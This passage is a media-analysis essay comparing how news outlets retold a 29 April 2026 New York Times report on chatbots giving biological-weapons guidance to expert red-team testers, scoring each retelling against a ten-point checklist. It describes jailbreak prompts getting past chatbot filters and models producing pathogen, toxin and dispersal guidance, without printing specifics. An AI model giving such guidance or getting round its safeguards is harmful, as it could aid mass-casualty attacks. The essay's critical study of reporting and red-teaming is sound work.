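# How news outlets retold the April 2026 New York Times report on chatbots and biological weapons

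## The New York Times report of 29 April 2026

On 29 April 2026 the New York Times published Gabriel J.X. Dance's article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Dance reported that AI chatbots had given detailed guidance on how to obtain, make and use biological weapons to experts who test them. Some of the answers came from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which anyone can use.

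SFist, a San Francisco news site, published *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) the same day, and within days outlets in several languages and with very different politics had published their own versions. Most of their writers worked from Dance's article alone. A retelling is an article that relies mainly on the Times report rather than on new reporting, and many readers will have read the story only in that form.

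Judging a retelling requires knowing the original fairly well, including its weaknesses. The Times syndicates its articles, meaning that it sells them to other newspapers. The Star, a Malaysian daily, published the full 49-paragraph report as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

### Relman and the unreleased chatbot

Dance opened the report with David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired him to examine a chatbot before its release. One evening, while he was working at home, the chatbot explained how to modify a notorious pathogen, then gave him a plan for releasing it that was meant to cause many casualties and keep the chance of arrest small. Some of the answers covered things he had not thought to ask about. He told the Times that he found their "deviousness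 and cunning" chilling, and he was shaken enough to go for a walk.

Specialists call this kind of work red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it behave dangerously, often for its maker and before release. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A company gives outside experts access to a model, often under a confidentiality agreement, and the experts try to draw out the worst answers they can. The company can then use their findings to train the model to refuse such requests or to add filters. Dance wrote that the company wanted Relman to "pressure-test" its product, and he never used the word red-teaming. Some retellings did, including the trade-press article *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests report*.

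Red-team testers look for failures, so one alarming answer shows that the model could produce it, but not how often an ordinary user would get anything similar. The product may also change between the test and the launch. Relman said that the company added some guardrails, or restrictions on what the chatbot will answer, after his testing, though he thought them insufficient. This episode is the most frightening in the article and the hardest for readers and other journalists to check. Relman's confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot, so outsiders cannot put the same questions to the released version. Dance attributed the content of the exchange to Relman and did not state whether he had seen a transcript of it.

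### The conversations with named chatbots

Relman belongs to a small group of experts whom AI companies enlist to look for catastrophic risks in their products. Some members of the group gave the Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations. These are the article's main evidence because they show what publicly available models had produced.

Most of the chats Dance described came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Esvelt has warned for years about the dangers of synthetic biology, which involves designing and building biological material in the laboratory. Dance noted that people in Esvelt's field regard him as "something of a Cassandra", after the prophetess of Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. In one of his chats, ChatGPT gave information on spreading biological material over an American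 city. In another, Gemini ranked diseases by the damage they could do to livestock farming. Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt withheld other chats because he thought they were too dangerous to share.

Esvelt sometimes wrote to the chatbots under an assumed role, but he often truthfully presented himself as a scientist with questions about viruses. His transcripts don't establish how a novice would fare, because an expert knows which questions to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. A beginner might get much less from the same chatbot. Relman's experience suggests that knowing what to ask may matter less, since he received useful-looking suggestions he had not requested, but it doesn't establish how a novice would fare either.

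Esvelt had made the same case in 2023 with a demonstration. He asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen capable of causing mass death, and by Dance's account the instructions were accurate, including the materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box into a White House meeting on biological risks. Dance did not name the colleague, but *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies him as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, and dates the visit to spring 2023.

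The Times also ran its own small tests. When it used prompts known to get past a chatbot's safety filters, a standard form of jail-breaking, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus at the centre of the White House demonstration. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the models' safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome".

Another conversation became a popular detail of the story. A scientist in the American Midwest, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal, had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to set out a detailed protocol for producing the virus behind a past pandemic. He found that the 8,000-word answer was not entirely accurate, but thought it could still have significantly helped a malicious person. Retellings that mention the answer's length but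 not its inaccuracy make the chatbot look more capable than he found it, while those that mention only the errors leave out why he was worried.

### What the outside experts made of the transcripts

As well as relying on the people who had supplied the chats, the Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack. He said the main difficulty for experienced people is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making the virus.

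Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all, and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. He too worried about experienced people using AI.

Early in the article, Dance wrote that, according to dozens of experts, AI and other recent technologies had raised the risk by widening the pool of people who could cause harm. Kuhn and Palacios described a narrower risk, that of giving more help to people who already have the skills. Both could be true, but they are different dangers, and Dance did not resolve the tension between them. The transcripts bear mainly on the narrower one. Dance also gave no count of how the seven reviewers divided, so readers cannot tell whether Hanke's and Kuhn's comments were typical.

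The Times report also briefly cited published research alongside the reviewers' comments. Some of it was alarming (ChatGPT outscored most expert virologists on laboratory questions), and some was reassuring about novices.

### The replies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

All three companies told the Times that they were constantly improving their systems and that the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. They also commented on particular chats.

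An OpenAI spokesperson said that Esvelt's ChatGPT example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", and that the company worked with biologists and the government on safeguards and regularly monitored for jailbreaking. Google's biologists reviewed Esvelt's chats with an earlier Gemini model and concluded that the information was publicly available and harmless. Google's spokesperson added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. But Dance cited a new report that found Google's latest model was worse than its leading rivals at refusing high-risk biological questions.

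Claude had described the toxin for use on animals, and Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disputed this, saying that plausible-sounding text is very far from what a person would need in order to act. She accepted that AI posed risks, and said Anthropic had set its models to refuse biological questions so readily that they turned away some harmless ones.

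The companies and the scientists were arguing about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do without it. Google's point about public availability is the weakest reply on uplift, because public facts can still take a person months to find, sort and connect, and Kuhn was concerned about help with planning rather than access to secrets. The claim that the chats lacked the necessary detail is stronger, because it addresses whether anyone could act on them. But the public has not seen the full transcripts, and the claim comes from the companies whose products produced them. Google's statement that newer models refuse can be tested, at least for the questions Dance described, but it does not account for the older models.

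Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a certain threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about it, the current model refused but suggested continuing with an older version, which went into detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. It is somewhat reassuring that a chat came from an older model, but less so if that model is still available.

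### The arrest in Gujarat

Only one case in the article concerned an alleged attacker. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat had arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of plotting an attack with ricin, a lethal toxin, for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. Dance presented the case as a sign that malicious actors were already using the technology. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that, going by public reports, the doctor had looked for information already available online. Google said it knew too little to comment.

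The syndicated text wrongly puts the arrest in August. The Gujarat Anti-Terrorist Squad arrested the doctor on 7 November 2025, according to a Press Trust of India report of 9 November that The Week reproduced as *Gujarat ATS nabs three consipiring to carry out terror attack* (2025). Six days after Dance's article appeared, India's National Investigation Agency announced charges against the doctor and two other men. ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bioterror plot* (2026) and News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), which both cover that announcement, also date the arrest to November 2025.

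The date is a minor error, but a retelling that repeats "August" almost certainly took it from the Times. The chatbot's role matters more. ThePrint's account of the agency's statement described the accused as working under the guidance of foreign handlers linked to Islamic State and did not mention a chatbot. This does not contradict the investigator, because a short press statement would not list everything in a case file. However, the Times's evidence is then only one official's remark that a suspect looked things up, with nothing on whether the answers helped him.

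Similar evidence appeared in September 2026, when the Times reporter Dustin Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic had shut down several scientists' work with its models, though it could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate.

### What the Times withheld

Relman asked the Times not to print the name of the pathogen and other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack, and the Times left them out. The report also omits the chatbot's name, which Relman could not disclose, and the chats that Esvelt would not share. As a result, the most dangerous material is missing from the published account. Dance described several other chats in general terms and named the product used in each.

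He also reported that the scientists were torn about going public. Esvelt and others worried that news articles might guide bad actors, but they hoped that public scrutiny would push the companies to make their products safer. Esvelt argued that companies cannot fix problems no expert has warned them about. He wanted them to censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

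His argument explains why an expert should tell the company, but it does less to explain why the public should know. The case for telling the public depends on the belief that companies respond more to embarrassment than to private advice. Relman's experience gives that belief some support, since he reported privately and thought the resulting fix inadequate. Without the specifics, readers can't verify how dangerous the worst chats were and have to rely on the adjectives of the people who saw them. Journalists retelling the story have little else to pass on. Retellings also increase the risk that worried the scientists, because each outlet decides for itself how much detail to print.

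### Framing

Two articles can contain the same facts and leave different impressions. Communication researchers study this as framing, and many of them start from a definition by the American political scientist Robert Entman. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to pick out certain parts of an event or situation and make them "more salient", so as to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar cultural symbol. Entman also argued that omissions may guide an audience as much as what the text includes.

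His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that one programme would certainly save 200 people, and 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. A second group read that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

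Entman gave frames four functions, and the Times report can serve as a first case for each of them.

A frame defines a problem by establishing what an agent is doing and with what harms and benefits. In Dance's headline, the agent is "A.I. Bots" and the action is telling scientists how to make biological weapons. The harm, which he describes early on, is a weapon that might kill millions. The technology's supporters expect faster experiments and new cures, and near the end Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, speaks of "tremendous upside". Dance presents these benefits as a reply to the problem, and they do not change how he defines it.

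Dance attributed the risk partly to weak safeguards and a reduced government role. The Trump administration had cut back its oversight of AI risks, and several senior biosecurity experts had left the executive branch without being replaced. A White House official responded that the administration was committed to keeping Americans safe and that some staff were still working on biodefence. Dance also named causes unrelated to chatbots, such as laboratory protocols scattered across the internet, companies that sell synthetic DNA to consumers, and private laboratories that take on parts of a project. He linked these by saying that a chatbot can now manage the logistics, which keeps AI central to his explanation.

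**Making moral judgements.** Dance conveyed moral judgement through quotations and verbs rather than stating it outright. He quoted Relman's phrase "deviousness and cunning", which are words for a villain. When he wrote that ChatGPT "ignored its own warning", he described a failed safeguard as if it were a person's bad faith. Such language shifts blame from the company to the program.

**Suggesting remedies** is the least developed of the four framing functions in the report. Esvelt's proposal to restrict biological information to approved users is the only substantial remedy for the chatbots themselves, and near the end sceptics object that restrictions could delay life-saving discoveries. Entman allowed for such gaps, noting that a frame need not perform all four functions and that many sentences in a text perform none.

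He warned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers, so comparing articles can show what each writer stressed but not what readers came to believe. The definition also did not unify the field as he had hoped. Almost thirty years later, McLeod, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, still described research on framing effects as fragmented. The 1993 definition is good enough for the limited purpose of identifying what a writer selected and where they placed it.

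### Ten points for comparing the retellings

The table lists ten facts from the Times report and where each appears in the copy that The Star carried. Checking which of these facts each retelling includes is easier than comparing impressions of tone across a dozen outlets and several languages.

| Point | What the Times reported | Paragraph (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most alarming exchange involved an unnamed product that Relman tested before release; it later got more guardrails | 2 and 5 |
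| 2 | Some experts supplied more than a dozen conversations | 6 |
| 3 | Most experts think a major biological catastrophe unlikely | 7 |
| 4 | The companies said that the chats gave too little detail to enable harm | 14 |
| 5 | The 8,000-word answer was not entirely accurate | 11 |
| 6 | Some chats came from older models | 25 |
| 7 | Research found chatbots of little help with the whole task of making a virus | 42 |
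| 8 | AI is one of several technologies raising the risk | 8 |
| 9 | The Trump administration reduced AI oversight, and biodefence budget requests fell by nearly 50% | 12 |
| 10 | The Times is suing OpenAI | 14 |

Points 1 and 3 to 7 are qualifications, statements that limit how alarming the findings are or how far they reach. Point 2, the number of conversations, is also one if the reader thinks about it, because a dozen or so chats that experts picked out are a small and unusual sample of what chatbots produce. Point 8 takes some of the blame off AI but does not reduce the danger.

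The item on the Trump administration is on the list because it makes the story political, not because it limits any of the story's claims. An outlet's decision to keep or drop it may reveal something about the outlet. Outlets could also mistake the fall of nearly 50 per cent for a cut in spending. The fall was in the administration's budget requests, and Congress decides what the government spends.

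The Times is suing OpenAI, alleging that it infringed the newspaper's copyright in developing its models, which OpenAI denies. Nothing suggests that the dispute shaped Dance's reporting, which is as critical of Google as of OpenAI, but readers of a critical article about a company would want the publisher to disclose that it is suing that company.

### The order of the article

In Dance's first sentence, a chatbot tells Relman how to plan a "massacre". The next four paragraphs describe the scene, and the transcripts follow. Dance doesn't mention until the seventh paragraph that a major catastrophe has never happened and that most experts think it unlikely. That paragraph also notes that there have been a few dozen fairly small biological attacks around the world since 1970. The eighth begins with "But" and turns to the millions who might die. Dance reports the companies' statement that the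 chats gave too little detail to enable harm in the fourteenth paragraph, after the main examples.

In those examples, the article also gives the more alarming version of a fact first. The tenth paragraph describes ChatGPT explaining how to spread "biological payloads" over a city. Paragraph 29 adds that the chatbot had first refused to model the dispersal of biological material and had then modelled the drift of something harmless. The article likewise mentions the toxin from Claude before explaining, in paragraph 26, that it was intended for use on animals. A subheading in the syndicated text reads "Historically catastrophic", which is Gemini's description of a threat to cattle, but readers who see it as a heading are unlikely to think of cattle.

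In defence of this order, long newspaper features commonly open with a person and a scene, and a rare event that could kill millions may deserve alarm even at low odds. Dance stated the low odds plainly in the first seventh of the piece, and in the second half he followed each of Esvelt's main examples almost at once with the company's answer. The article does well by the ordinary standards of newspaper fairness. But Entman criticised those standards because a journalist can scatter opposing facts through a text without changing its consistent dominant frame. The doubts in Dance's article are mostly scattered in this way. The doubt that bears most directly on the headline, the finding that chatbots are not much help with the full range of tasks in making a virus, appears in paragraph 42, although sceptics make a rough version of the point in paragraph 13.

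A writer condensing this long article in a hurry will probably draw on its beginning, and might miss the older models and the research on making a virus simply because they come later. The other eight points all fall within the first fourteen paragraphs.

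## Reprints, summaries and technology sites

English-language retellings began appearing the day the Times published its report. Over the following week, they ranged from a complete licensed copy to a two-paragraph digest.

The scores in this section come from the ten-point checklist, which gives a retelling one mark for each point it covers in substance and half a mark for each it covers in part. Scoring involves judgement, and another reader's total might differ by half a mark or so. All ten points count equally, although mentioning the low odds of a catastrophe probably affects a reader's impression far more than mentioning the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

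### The first day

SFist's headline was slightly milder than the Times's. It attributed the claim to scientists ("Scientists say") and referred to "advice on creating biological weapons", which promises less than telling people how to make them. The opening sentence said that several chatbots "on the market" offered experts detailed information on turning pathogens into "potential weapons". Further down, the article described Relman's exchange as part of a "hypothetical release scenario". Dance used no such qualifier for the weapons or for Relman's scenario.

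SFist's summary scores 3½. It included the companies' denial and explained that online protocols, mail-order DNA and outsourced laboratory work also contribute to the risk. It mentioned the safeguards that followed Relman's test, but not that the product was unreleased. SFist also wrote that the Trump administration had scaled back biodefence "funding", whereas the Times had reported a fall in budget requests.

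SFist's summary didn't mention that most experts think a major catastrophe unlikely. It did report that an attack would take "significant expertise", which is a little stronger than the Times's "some real-world expertise", but a reader who knows only that an attack is difficult can still believe that one is coming. SFist also wrote that other researchers had "confirmed" Esvelt's account of what the chatbots produced. The seven outside experts had read transcripts and given opinions on them, but "confirmed" could suggest that somebody had checked whether the instructions worked.

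Gadget Review, a consumer technology site, was much less careful on the same day. C. da Costa opened *Leading AI Models Just Taught Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* by claiming that chatbots were giving instructions for biological warfare "to anyone who asks", and added that they were lowering the barrier to bioterrorism to "basic internet skills". The Times report supports neither phrase. Nearly all the people who asked were specialists, ChatGPT had at first refused one of Esvelt's requests, and Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all.

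Most of da Costa's figures concern a separate subject, the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Dance had given one paragraph to a study of this software in *Science* and noted that the researchers suggested a fix. Da Costa put the study in the subheading, the list of key takeaways and a section of its own, with the claim that DNA vendors had at first missed 75 per cent of the AI-designed toxin sequences. Da Costa wrote that Microsoft researchers made the sequences with "consumer AI" and submitted them through commercial vendors. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, quotes a different account of both steps, in which the team used three open-source AI packages and tested the designs against screening software. So the study was not about the chatbots that people use for homework and work emails, although da Costa presented those as the danger.

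The article ended by crediting the Biden administration with responding to the problem. Joe Biden had left office in January 2025, and the Times had reported that his successor's administration was reducing oversight. Da Costa's article scores 1½, for including the companies' reply and for describing Relman's chatbot as unnamed. Ground News (2026), an aggregator that groups articles about the same event, nevertheless stated that Gadget Review "broke the news". Gadget Review's article may just have been the earliest in the group, but the label presented a weak retelling as the original report.

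### Syndicated copies

The Star reprinted the whole report on 30 April, with British spelling and a copyright line for the New York Times Company. The reprint scores ten out of ten.

A newspaper that buys a syndicated article receives a finished text, with every qualification where the reporter put it. For example, ChatGPT's refusal to model the spread of biological material still appears next to the answer it then gave. The newspaper's editors may change the headline or make cuts, but they do not have to work out which facts matter.

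The Times report has about 2,000 words and SFist's version has about 500, so even a careful writer must leave out most of the original. Reassuring qualifications are especially easy to lose because, unlike the alarming claims they qualify, they usually make sense only in context. For example, to report that the Midwestern scientist found errors in the 8,000-word answer, a writer first has to explain who he was and what he asked for.

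Syndicated copies repeat an article's faults too. The Star's reprint gave the wrong month for the arrest in Gujarat and, like the original, put the research on making a virus almost at the end. A licensed copy may also give no indication of how other journalists judged the story.

Copying a text word for word doesn't guarantee balance either. The MIT Media Lab, where Esvelt works, has a page that quotes Dance's article word for word but starts at the paragraph on Esvelt's conversations, which is the tenth in The Star's copy. This leaves out Relman's evening at the laptop and the statement, three paragraphs before the page's starting point, that most experts think a catastrophe is unlikely. A university laboratory has an ordinary reason to begin with its own researcher, but the page still affects readers as a selective summary would.

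### Who got past the safeguards

Mugglehead, a Vancouver investment magazine, published *Yet another scare* (2026) on 1 May. "Scare" can mean a false alarm, and "yet another" suggests that the reader is tired of them, but the article contains no scepticism. According to its opening sentence, scientists had shared "highly concerning research" exposing how chatbots can deliver "precise instructions" for biological weapons, though they had shared only a set of conversations, which is much less than research.

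The weariness seems to come from the amount of similar news. Mugglehead listed some of it: a new AI Biosecurity Office in Australia, a British competition for tools to detect and counter biological threats, and GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI had released on 16 April and that critics thought could help people design deadlier viruses. It also mentioned a February article in *Science* that called for strict controls on high-risk biological data. This background is useful because it places the Times report in a debate already under way. Mugglehead weakened it somewhat by calling the Times's findings the latest development to prompt governments to act, shortly before noting that Australia had acted before the Times published.

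Mugglehead's worst error was to include Relman among the experts who had tested public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and handed over the transcripts. Relman had tested an unreleased product whose maker he could not name, and the Times did not report that he had handed over anything. The mistake makes it seem that the most frightening scene in the story involved products that many readers have on their phones. SFist and da Costa came close to the same error. SFist introduced the chatbots as products on the market before turning to Relman, and da Costa wrote that Relman had tested "popular AI models".

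Mugglehead scores one mark, for reporting that scientists had supplied more than a dozen transcripts.

It also wrote that "persistent prompting" had often broken through weak guardrails. "Often" goes beyond the evidence, but the sentence does make clear that people did the prompting. An article in the technology trade press stated that advanced chatbots had "bypassed safety protocols", which suggests that the chatbots acted outside their makers' control. In the Times report, people got past the filters with prompts already known to work, or asked their questions and the filters did not stop the answers. SFist correctly described users applying known techniques.

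The difference affects what a reader thinks should be done. A company can strengthen a weak filter and have outsiders test it again, but a system that evades its own controls is a much deeper problem, and nothing in the Times report shows one. The Times had hinted at evasion when it wrote that ChatGPT "ignored its own warning", so the trade-press writer may only have expanded on that hint. The same writer said that "experts" found "deviousness and cunning" in what the models produced, but only Relman used those words, and only about one product.

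### Ynetnews and Newser

Two outlets summarised the story without adding their own research, but presented the same facts differently. Ynetnews, the English-language site of the Israeli news outlet Ynet, published *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The headline is almost the same as the Times's, with the source added. The subheading gives the experts' warning and then the companies' reply that their tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world harm, which the Times does not include until paragraph 14.

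The opening paragraph attributes the claim to a group of biosecurity experts and to the transcripts. Readers learn by the second paragraph that a major attack "remains unlikely", and a photo caption repeats this. In Entman's terms, placement and repetition make the reassurance more salient, though writers more often use them for the alarming part of a story.

Ynetnews scores 7, the highest total of any summary here. It kept the unreleased product, the number of conversations, the low odds, the companies' denial and the errors in the long answer. It correctly described the budget figures as requests and included the White House's response. It hinted that some chats came from older models by reporting that Google's newer ones would refuse some of the questions. It included the point about hands-on skill but not the research behind it. It omitted only the other technologies that raise the risk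 and the Times's lawsuit.

Ynetnews departed from the Times report in a few places. The Times had described the long answer as a protocol for a virus that "once caused a pandemic", while Ynetnews called it a "pandemic-era virus". Most readers in 2026 will take that to mean Covid-19, which the Times did not suggest. Ynetnews also wrote that several experts thought the risk was "no longer theoretical". The Times doesn't report them saying this, though its account of the arrest in India may have given the writer the idea. Ynetnews handled the date of that arrest better than the Times did, perhaps by luck, by giving it only as "last year".

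Newser, which condenses other outlets' stories, published *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) on 3 May. The article is about 250 words long. Its headline quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on why biology worries him. Beneath it, Newser writes that "Chatbots are quietly teaching how to build bioweapons", and attributes this to the latest "deep dive" in the Times.

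"Quietly" suggests that the conversations in the Times report went unnoticed, but experts set out to provoke them, several at the companies' request. "Teaching" implies that someone learned, and nobody in the report learned to build a weapon from a chatbot. The article opens by describing AI as "edging into territory" that has long kept biodefence experts awake, then moves directly to Relman.

Newser scores half a mark for making clear that Relman's exchange happened during a test conducted for a company. It left out that experts think a catastrophe is unlikely, along with everything the companies had said about the chats. For balance, it said only that AI firms and some researchers expect large medical benefits, so readers see the companies praising their technology but not responding to the concerns.

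Lack of space explains some of this but not all, because Newser's writer had clearly read well into the original. The summary quotes Nelson's "flimsy wooden fence" from paragraph 32 and mentions the test in paragraph 40 in which ChatGPT beat most virologists. It leaves out the research, two paragraphs later, that found chatbots of little help with making a virus from scratch. It also had room for the six words "Experts consider a major attack unlikely." In Newser's favour, it told readers to go to the full Times article for expert reactions and specific examples, and the missing material is there.

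### Futurism's "specific, actionable instructions"

Futurism, a technology news site, ran the most alarming headline of the group. Joe Wilkins opened *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* by asking whether an AI assistant should refuse to help engineer a "doomsday pathogen", and answered that evidently not every AI company thinks so. Frontier models are the most capable that companies have built. AInauten News (2026), an aggregator, lists the article under 3 May.

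The word "specific" is fair, because the Times described the answers as lucid and detailed, and the companies disputed only whether the detail was enough to let someone cause harm.

"Actionable" is harder to judge because it has two meanings. It can mean that a text contains steps a person could try to follow, which is true of some of the chats, or that a person who followed them would succeed, which nobody had shown. Hanke's phrase "remarkably creative and realistic" comes closest to supporting the headline, but he was describing some of the strategies for spreading infection. Kuhn's comment was about help for skilled biologists, and Sanderford rejected the claim in its stronger sense. The evidence would have supported "detailed" instead.

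The claim gets stronger in the body of the article. Wilkins wrote that a model gave a scientist "viable instructions" for engineering a deadly pathogen and using it in a massive attack. "Viable" is Wilkins's own word, and it means the instructions would work. Relman told the Times that the answers were devious, cunning and chilling, but the Times did not quote him on whether the laboratory steps were sound, or report that the seven outside reviewers had seen his exchange.

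The Futurism headline also refers to "models" in the plural, and "giving" suggests they do it all the time. The text refers to "at least one frontier AI model", which is accurate, and describes a single test of an unreleased product. The plural would also have been defensible, because the Times reported worrying answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But Wilkins left out all those conversations, so Futurism's readers see evidence about only one model.

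That omission distorts the companies' replies. Sanderford had been talking about a toxin recipe from Claude, and OpenAI's spokesperson about one of Esvelt's chats with ChatGPT. Without these examples, both companies appear to be commenting on Relman's chatbot, and a reader might guess that one of them made it. OpenAI's spokesperson had said that the chat did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Futurism applied those words to "this kind of expert stress testing" instead, so OpenAI seems to be denying that the testing causes harm, which nobody had claimed. Ynetnews attached the quotation to the right chat.

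In a smaller mix-up, Wilkins wrote that Relman withheld both the pathogen and the company's name for fear of inspiring an attack. Relman did withhold the pathogen and other specifics for that reason, but he withheld the company's name because of a confidentiality agreement. Wilkins's version leaves out that an AI company can stop an expert from telling the public which product alarmed him.

Wilkins did add a source, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025) for the US research institute RAND. They held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. Contrary to Palacios, they also argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that such work requires unwritten, hands-on knowledge. The paper supports Wilkins's point that the risk is not confined to future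 models, but he described it loosely. He wrote of models guiding "laymen" through making a weapon and attacking with it, whereas Brent and McKelvey conducted the dialogues themselves and their test case was producing the virus. The paper is the only research in his Futurism article, which omits the reassuring findings that the Times had cited alongside the alarming ones.

The last sentence of Wilkins's article is much calmer than the headline. He called cataclysmic attacks with AI "highly unlikely" and gave this as his own impression, while the Times had attributed the weaker "unlikely" to most experts. He ended by expressing horror that motivated terrorists can easily find "relevant information". That is a weaker claim than the second paragraph's reference to viable instructions, and OpenAI and Google might almost have conceded it, since both had argued that the information was already public.

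Wilkins scores 2, with a full mark for reporting that the product was unreleased and that safeguards were added later, and half a mark each for covering the low odds and the companies' replies. Although his writing was less calm than that of SFist, Ynetnews, Newser and Mugglehead, he left out a detail they all repeated, the kind of place where the chatbot had proposed releasing the pathogen.

### A report from Inc.

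*‘Deviousness and cunning’*, on the news portal SarkariForms, is a copy of an article from Inc., an American business magazine, so it does not count as a separate retelling. Its closing line gives inc.com as the original source, and the text mentions companies that did not respond to "Inc.'s requests for comment".

Inc. opened with scientists warning of a "novel and dangerous capability" of chatbots. The capability wasn't very novel, since Esvelt had carried out his White House demonstration in 2023. The article then described what publicly available models can do and quoted Relman without mentioning that his chatbot was unreleased. This could lead readers to think the chatbot was publicly available, as Mugglehead wrongly stated.

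The rest is considerably better because Inc. asked the companies for statements. Google replied that the answers "lack actionable specificity", which almost directly contradicts Futurism's headline. It added that the model that gave them was no longer available in the Gemini app. The Times had reported only that the chats came from an earlier model, not whether people could still use it. Google's statement leaves open whether developers could still reach the model another way.

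Anthropic told Inc. why Claude sends some users to an older version, in a fuller and clearer explanation than Sanderford's short answer in the Times. The company matches its safeguards to what each model can do, so a newer model that detects a harmful conversation may redirect the user to one that "would not provide meaningful uplift". If the older model cannot help an attacker, it does not need such strict filters. But this reasoning depends on Anthropic's estimate of what the older model can do, and the Times had found that that model went into detail about a threat to crops. OpenAI did not reply to Inc.

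Citing the Council on Strategic Risks, a US security think tank, the Inc. article also reported that the president's request for biodefence spending had fallen by about half, to $27 billion, for the 2026 fiscal year. This account agrees with the Times's "nearly 50%", identifies the document behind that figure, and makes clear that it refers to a request, whereas SFist had written of funding. The dollar amount is third-hand in the portal's copy, so anyone who wants to rely on it would do well to check it with the Council.

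Inc. cited an Indian Express report that officials had recovered evidence from the ChatGPT history of the doctor arrested in India. This goes slightly further than the investigator's remark in the Times, but it still does not show that the chatbot's answers helped him. Inc. also carelessly wrote that he "was plotting" an attack, an accusation the Times had attributed to the police. It added a January investigation by the British broadcaster LBC, which found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could be prompted to give instructions for making several poisons. The Times report had not covered xAI, which did not answer Inc. either.

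Inc.'s article scores 6. It said that a catastrophe is unlikely, that the instructions were not always accurate and that several developments besides AI have made dangerous information easier to get. It mentioned the need for training but left out the research. On the Trump administration's retreat from oversight, it said only that the country had "moved slowly" on regulation.

### The scores compared

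| Retelling | Points given in substance | Points given in part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFist | 4, 8 | 1, 7, 9 | 3½ |
| da Costa | 4 | 1 | 1½ |
| The Star | all | none | 10 |
| Mugglehead | 2 | none | 1 |
| Newser | none | 1 | ½ |
| Wilkins | 1 | 3, 4 | 2 |
| Ynetnews | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 6, 7 | 7 |
| Inc., in the copy on SarkariForms | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9 | 6 |

The longer summaries kept more of the Times report's points. Ynetnews has about 900 words and Inc. about 750, while the others have 500 or fewer. The two long ones also kept more points per hundred words than any of the short ones. A likely reason is that nearly every writer began with about a hundred words on Relman and the most striking chats, which leaves little room in a short article. Wilkins, da Costa and Mugglehead then used much of the remaining space for material from outside the Times report.

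A fact's position in the Times report only partly explains whether the summaries included it. The summaries mostly omitted the older models and the research on making a virus, which come late in the report. Inc. included the point about older models but got it directly from Google. However, only Ynetnews and Mugglehead, among the summaries in the table, gave the number of conversations, which is in paragraph 6. None mentioned the lawsuit, which the Times disclosed in the same paragraph as the companies' denial.

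The checklist leaves out some useful qualifications. Da Costa, Ynetnews and Inc. all mentioned the toxin recipe from Claude without adding that Claude had described it for use on animals. The trade-press article called the toxin "lethal", though the recipe in the Times report was for something that would sterilise rodents.

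## Breitbart, Gateway Pundit and StrategyPage

Breitbart, an American news site that strongly supports Donald Trump, published its version on 29 April, the same day as the Times report. Most of the article is an ordinary summary with some common faults, but it ends with a political passage that has no basis in the Times report. One of the article's factual errors appeared on another site eighteen days later.

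### What Breitbart kept and dropped

The table follows the order of the Times report. The paragraph numbers are those of the copy in The Star.

| Passage in the Times report | Paragraph | Breitbart |
|---|---|---|
| Relman's account of the unreleased chatbot | 1 to 5 | kept |
| The conversations that experts shared | 6 | kept, with an error in the number |
| Most experts think a major catastrophe unlikely | 7 | dropped |
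| Examples from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | 10 | kept |
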